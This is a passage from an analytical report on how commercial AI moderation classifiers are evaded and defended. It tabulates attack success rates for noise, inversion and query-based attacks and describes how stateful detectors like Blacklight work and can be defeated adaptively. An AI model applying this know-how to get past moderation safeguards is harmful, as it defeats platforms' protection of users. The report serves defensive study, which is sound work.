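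Regulators are also looking beyond content detection. Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, reports that the EU called in preliminary findings for better verification of advertisers and easier reporting by users.

Checks on accounts depend on the platform's ability to tell real accounts from manufactured ones. In August 2026, Meta reported finding about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta believes the owners were probably storing them so that they would look established when used. At the earlier estimate of eight accounts per picture, they would be enough to get about 72,000 optimised pictures past a detector. This doesn't mean anyone planned to use them that way, but it suggests that a determined group could get enough accounts to keep going despite bans. However, Meta did find these accounts, apparently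 before most of them had posted much.

### Whether anyone would notice an optimised attack

There is good evidence that real evaders use crude methods. It is harder to show that they don't use optimised attacks, because most searches for such attacks could have missed them.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether their tool, Malèna, could find optimised pictures. They made 200 to fool Yahoo's model, which missed all of them, and Malèna caught 196. So if advertisers had posted many pictures like these, Malèna should have collected them. But when the researchers looked through their collection, they counted a picture as optimised only if its changes were almost invisible and it got past all four detectors. An attack built for one detector often fails on another, so they might not have counted a picture tuned only to Baidu's.

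Optimised changes can also be visible. Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks on a commercial detector left noticeable noise, and someone sorting pictures by eye would probably have put the results with the 2,130 noisy advertisements. Most of those advertisements probably used ordinary noise, which was easy to add and worked, but the study of those advertisements can't rule out that a few used a more sophisticated method.

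Users wouldn't reveal the difference either. They might report an optimised pornographic picture because it is pornographic, and a reviewer would remove it with no obvious reason to think that anyone had fooled the filter on purpose. The platform would then record the incident, if at all, as an ordinary error. This is a problem for Apruzzese and colleagues' search of the AI Incident Database, which could find only attacks that somebody had recognised and made public.

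Crude and optimised attacks are also harder to tell apart than the debate suggests. An advertiser who makes 1,238 versions of one picture and keeps using those that survive moderation is slowly searching for weaknesses in a hidden model, without any mathematics. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) likewise notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best instead of calculating gradients.

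The work involved probably keeps most evaders from going further, but AI agents could take over much of the engineering that a reliable attack tool now requires. Meta said in August 2026 that it hadn't yet seen attackers use such agents extensively at scale, and that the defenders' advantage was real "but likely not indefinite".

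## What providers and platforms can do

No defence tested so far stops every kind of evasion, and most either block some harmless posts or make the service less useful to customers. A platform can add some defences itself, such as cleaning up pictures before sending them to the API, but others, such as retraining the model, depend on the provider.

### Filtering pictures before checking them

A median filter replaces each colour value in a picture with the middle value of those around it. If eight neighbouring values are 100 and the ninth is a white speck at 255, the median is 100 and the speck disappears. An averaging filter would turn the speck into 117, leaving a faint smudge. Averaging suits Gaussian noise better, because the small random errors in both directions partly cancel out.

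In their 2019 tests, Li and colleagues applied both kinds of filter to altered images before sending them to the five commercial services. The table shows how often the altered pornographic images passed, first without filtering and then with it.

| Service | Salt-and-pepper noise, median filter | Gaussian noise, median filter | Gaussian noise, averaging filter | Black and white dots, averaging filter |
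|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 100% → 8% | 46% → 37% | 46% → 22% | 98% → 79% |
| Alibaba | 100% → 7% | 3% → 42% | 3% → 10% | 88% → 48% |
| Azure | 100% → 100% | 56% → 40% | 56% → 20% | 88% → 16% |
| Baidu | 100% → 90% | 2% → 4% | 2% → 5% | 100% → 22% |
| Google | 100% → 100% | 54% → 43% | 54% → 38% | 100% → 100% |

The median filter nearly eliminated the salt-and-pepper attack at AWS and Alibaba but made no difference at Azure or Google. Filtering may have helped somewhat even where the attack's success rate was 100 percent, since the researchers could keep adding noise until the attack worked. The salt-and-pepper noise that got through the averaging filter at Azure, Baidu and Google was almost twice as strong as in the original attack.

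Filters can also make detection worse. Against Alibaba's detector, the median filter raised the success rate of Gaussian noise from 3 to 42 percent and that of greyscale from 0 to 22 percent, even though greyscale adds no noise for a filter to remove. The filter presumably smoothed away detail that the detector needed, in which case it would also make the detector miss more unaltered pictures. Li and colleagues say both filters reduced accuracy somewhat, but they don't give a figure.

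Of the attacks that learn from repeated answers, the median filter stopped the local search, which relies on the effects of tiny changes, but reduced the success of the boundary-type attack by only about 10 percent.

A platform could avoid most of the harm by sending the API both the upload and a filtered copy, and blocking the picture if the service flags either. Both versions of an altered picture would then have to pass, so the success rate of a fixed edit couldn't exceed the lower of the two figures in the table. For Gaussian noise at Alibaba, that limit is 3 percent instead of 42.

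The same idea could work even better against colour inversion, because inverting a negative restores the original. Inversion got 44 percent of flagged images past Amazon's service, and a platform that also sent a negative of every upload should catch nearly all of them. But each extra copy adds another API charge and another chance that a harmless picture will be flagged by mistake. An evader who discovered the extra check could also switch to a different edit.

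### Training on altered examples

A provider can add altered pictures, with the correct labels, to the model's training data. This is known as adversarial training. In their 2025 experiments on two-way choices such as cats or dogs, Marchiori and colleagues compared nine ways of doing it. Altered pictures made up a fifth of the training data, and the researchers measured the benefit as

$$\text{mitigation}=\frac{\text{success rate before}-\text{success rate after}}{\text{success rate before}}$$

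A fall from 80 to 20 percent is a mitigation of 75 percent, while a rise from 2 to 3 percent is a mitigation of −50 percent.

The most effective method creates new altered pictures throughout training, aimed at the model's current weaknesses. For attacks that had originally worked more than 60 percent of the time, it often cut the success rate by more than 60 percent. Even after a cut of that size, an attack that had worked 80 percent of the time could still work about 32 percent of the time. Training on a mixture of simple edits, such as noise, blur and greyscale, gave smaller but more consistent benefits and did poorly against strong attacks.

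Adversarial training made models easier to fool in a fifth of the tests. In those tests, the attacks' success rate rose by an average of 36 percent, which would take a rate of 10 percent to 13.6 percent. In the few cases where the training made the strongest attacks more successful, the average increase was less than 3 percent. A provider worried about attacks that often succeed therefore has good reason to use adversarial training, as long as it doesn't cause too many errors on ordinary pictures.

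Estimates of that cost differ widely. With eight of Marchiori and colleagues' nine methods, performance on unaltered pictures changed by less than 0.15 percent on average, and with the ninth it fell by 4.26 percent. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, found a much higher cost on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of two. Adversarial training cut the error rate under one transfer attack from 73.8 to 14.4 percent, but the error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8 to 14.6 percent. If a share $p$ of all pictures are attacks, the two models make equally many errors when

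$$0.078(1-p)+0.738p=0.146(1-p)+0.144p$$

which gives $p\approx 0.10$. The more robust model would therefore make fewer errors only if more than about one upload in ten were an attack. If an error on an attack did ten times the harm of an ordinary error, one in 90 would be enough. The high cost fits the warning from Raff and colleagues that robustness usually reduces accuracy, but Marchiori and colleagues' results show that it doesn't always do so by much.

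Neither experiment involved moderation. The closest result is the one from Li, Ma and colleagues on hidden harmful text, where training cut misses from 95.0 to 13.5 percent but raised false alarms from 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Suppose one upload in 1,000 contains such text. For each additional harmful image caught, the trained model would also block

$$\frac{0.999\times(0.082-0.016)}{0.001\times(0.950-0.135)}\approx 81$$

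additional harmless ones. If one upload in 100 contained hidden text, the figure would be about 8. This kind of training could therefore suit a forum with a serious hidden-text problem but would be a bad bargain for most websites.

After training, a quarter of the messages buried in a mass of other text still passed, compared with 2.4 percent of those in tiny type. The test images used the same kinds of disguise as the training images. Training small models on ordinary labelled posts barely helped against the repeated rewriting that Jian and colleagues tested. Training seems to work mainly against disguises like those in the training data, so a provider would have to keep collecting examples of new disguises.

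### Giving attackers less information

A score-based attack relies on small changes in the score. If a service rounds its scores to the nearest tenth, 0.931 and 0.929 both become 0.9, and the attacker can't tell which edit to the input helped. The attacker then has to make larger edits or switch to a decision-based attack.

In 2019, AWS and Alibaba already returned only rough scores, and Google returned words instead of scores. Google's use of words ruled out the local search on its service but not the boundary-type attack. Returning only a yes or no would hinder attackers more, but customers could no longer set different limits for swimwear and nudity or send borderline pictures to human reviewers.

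Query limits are hard for providers to set. Every successful repeated-query attack on moderation services in 2019 took 3,000 queries or fewer, and over half took 1,000 or fewer. According to Chen and colleagues, Google allowed 1,800 queries a minute that year, so even the longest attack would have fitted within two minutes. A limit of a few hundred queries a day would slow attackers, but a marketplace that receives 10,000 photographs a day couldn't use the service.

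A platform can limit its own users much more easily, because few people need to post hundreds of pictures a day. With a limit of 20 a day, the 311-query attack on a commercial detector described earlier would take one account 16 days, even if the platform didn't penalise users for flagged pictures. The platform could raise the limit for established sellers or news organisations.

None of this affects simple edits, which need neither scores nor repeated queries.

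### Comparing successive queries

Stateful detection looks for the trail of near-identical pictures that a repeated-query attack leaves. Chen and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. Its training makes the lists similar for pictures that look alike, including slightly rotated or brightened copies.
2. The detector stores the lists for each user's recent queries.
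3. For each new query, it finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and averages their distances from it.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack, clears the user's history and can cancel the account.

In symbols, with $E(x)$ for the list of numbers and $x_1$ to $x_{50}$ for the most similar earlier pictures, the detector reports an attack when

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\lVert E(x)-E(x_j)\rVert<\delta$$

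The researchers set the threshold $\delta$ to flag 0.1 percent of a set of ordinary pictures. In tests on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack always succeeded, but it took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. If the attacker lost an account with each detection, altering one picture would use up 288 accounts. The most successful attack that the researchers designed to avoid detection still triggered 97 detections.

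The Boundary Attack triggered a detection about every 51 queries, the maximum possible rate because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. At that rate, the 311-query attack would trigger only about six detections. An attack that combines a surrogate with three or four queries would finish before the detector had enough queries to compare, and a pure transfer attack makes no series of queries to detect.

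*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster detector. It rounds a picture's colour values coarsely, computes a hash of each short run of values, and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. It rejects a query if more than 25 of these hashes match those of an earlier picture from any account, so changing accounts doesn't help the attacker.

The detection system Blacklight detected every attack in tests with five methods and four image-recognition tasks. For four of the methods, it needed an average of two to seven queries to detect an attack and caught at least 95 percent of attack queries. It needed 19 to 48 queries to detect the fifth, the Boundary Attack. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Chen and colleagues' detector caught less than 2 percent of attack queries because it reset after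 each detection, and 78 to 100 percent of attackers who continued with new accounts succeeded.

The attacks in these tests typically needed hundreds to tens of thousands of queries, more than many attacks on moderation services need. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated shorter attacks by keeping only a sample of each attack's queries. Blacklight still detected at least 90 percent of the attacks by each method when 100 queries were kept, and between 31 and 100 percent, depending on the method, when 10 were kept.

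Blacklight's false alarm rate was below 0.1 percent on research collections in which nearly every picture is different. On a real website, however, thousands of people may post the same meme, and a seller may upload five photographs of one sofa. Blacklight would treat many of these as attacks. A provider could handle exact copies by repeating its earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information, but cropped or resized copies would be harder to handle.

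Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a marketplace sending 10,000 pictures a day would trigger about ten false detections daily. Cancelling its account after the first would be unreasonable. Rejecting only the flagged queries is more practical, since the marketplace could have people check those ten pictures. Chen and colleagues estimate that storing a 100-hour query history would cost the provider at most 14 cents a month for a customer who constantly used Google's maximum rate.

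*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that attacks adapted to these defences could defeat four of them, including both described here. The detectors are hard to improve partly because a stricter one also flags more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

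A newer detector, described in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), did better against an adaptive attack, which succeeded only by adding a lot of noise. The paper argues that this much noise defeats the purpose of the attack. That may be true where the change has to be invisible, but people advertising pornography already post visibly noisy pictures.

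Stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones, is still worth trying on the API because few other defences target attackers who practise there before posting. A new developer account that sends 300 versions of one pornographic picture within minutes produces traffic very different from a marketplace's. None of these tests involved a commercial moderation service, so we don't know how well stateful detection would work on one.

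### Using larger models and human reviewers

Some evidence suggests that more capable models are harder to fool. Jian and colleagues' attack, which rewrites posts repeatedly, got 80.3 percent of posts past seven leading language models on average, compared with 91.2 percent for a group of much smaller ones. Both rates are far too high for a platform to rely on the model alone.

The evidence on images is weaker. OpenAI's service, built on GPT-4o, did no better than Google's on pornography. But Alecci and colleagues note that Google and Amazon disclose too little about their models for others to classify them, so the comparison can't show whether the type of model affected the results.

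Li, Ma and colleagues also instructed a large multimodal model to examine each image step by step. The share of harmful images that passed fell from 90.4 to 83.2 percent, while false alarms rose from 1.5 to 4.2 percent. If one upload in 1,000 contained hidden text, the model would block about 375 more harmless images for each additional harmful one it caught. The instructions made no difference when the letters were worked into scenery, presumably because reasoning can't help with words the model hasn't detected.

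People are often better than automated systems at understanding disguised content, as the phone test of altered reviews showed. Alecci and colleagues recommend sending uncertain or high-risk cases for further automated or human review, but they didn't measure how much this would help.

The benefit of having people review uncertain cases depends on the scores that altered pictures receive. A picture from a decision-based attack might score 0.49 on a service with a limit of 0.5. Reviewers who check everything between 0.3 and 0.5 would probably catch it, but they would never see an edited picture that scores 0.05. Alecci and colleagues report how many edited pictures passed but not their scores, so we can't tell how many such a review would have caught.

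Human review is also slow and expensive. The specialists who labelled posts for Jian and colleagues each handled about 100 a day, at 2.45 yuan (roughly a third of a US dollar) per post. At that pace, one person would need 100 working days to review 1 percent of a million uploads. Routine review is probably faster than careful labelling for research, but it would still cost far more than the tenth of a cent that AWS charges to check a picture.

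### Reporting weaknesses and testing for them

The five providers welcomed Li and colleagues' warnings in 2019, but the researchers don't say what, if anything, the providers changed. Outsiders could see how the dataset maintainers responded to the warning about poisoning, because the maintainers published their hashes.

Researchers also have to decide how much to publish. Jian and colleagues are releasing their testing framework under controlled access and withholding the raw rewritten posts. Li, Ma and colleagues share their images and code only with researchers who apply from accredited universities or verified industrial laboratories. These restrictions make the material harder for evaders to reuse, but they also hinder small platforms from testing their defences.

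It isn't clear how freely outsiders may test commercial services. Jian and colleagues say, without citing particular clauses, that the terms of the language-model providers they used permit safety research and attempts to find weaknesses. Their statement covers general-purpose models, and the terms for a moderation API could differ. Permission from an API provider also wouldn't allow anyone to upload prohibited pictures to a platform that uses the API.

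Platforms are better placed to run such tests, and Alecci and colleagues recommend doing so periodically with realistic edits. A platform could take 1,000 pictures it has already removed, apply three ordinary edits to each, and send the 3,000 edited copies to the API whenever the provider changes its model. At AWS's basic price, each round would cost $3.
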